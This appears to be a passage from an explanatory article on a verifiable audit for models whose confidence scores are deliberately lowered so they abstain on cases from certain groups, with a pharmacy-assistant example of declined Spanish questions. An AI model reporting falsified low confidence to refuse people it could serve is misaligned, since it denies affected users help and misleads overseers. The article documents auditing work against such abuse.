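1. An auditor collects cases with known answers, including cases from the groups that may be affected.
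2. The company runs its model on them and supplies a cryptographic proof that the confidence scores really come from that model. The proof doesn't reveal how the model works.
3. The software sorts the cases by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy at each level. If answers with 60% confidence are right 95% of the time, the model is far less confident than it should be.

Testing accuracy alone would miss the abuse, because a model can give the right answer while reporting too little confidence in it. Averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over all cases can nearly hide it too. In one of the researchers' tests, on income data, artificial uncertainty raised the average gap only from 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points, but the gap was 9.2 points at the confidence level where the affected cases were concentrated.

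The check works only if the auditor's cases include enough of the people affected, and it became less reliable as the researchers removed such cases. The proof is also slow for large models. It took less than a second per case for the income model but up to 333 seconds for an image model, and at that rate 1,000 images would take almost four days. The models the researchers tested sort cases into categories and are much smaller than the language models behind assistants.

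A model can also be underconfident by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of abuse. The pharmacy chain might well fail the check. For example, the assistant's average confidence on the 50 declined Spanish questions might be 60%, while 80% of its answers to them were right. That gap would look the same whether the company had tuned the scores on English questions or had wanted fewer Spanish-speaking customers. The auditor would have to ask how the company set the scores, and test again after the company recalibrated them on Spanish questions.
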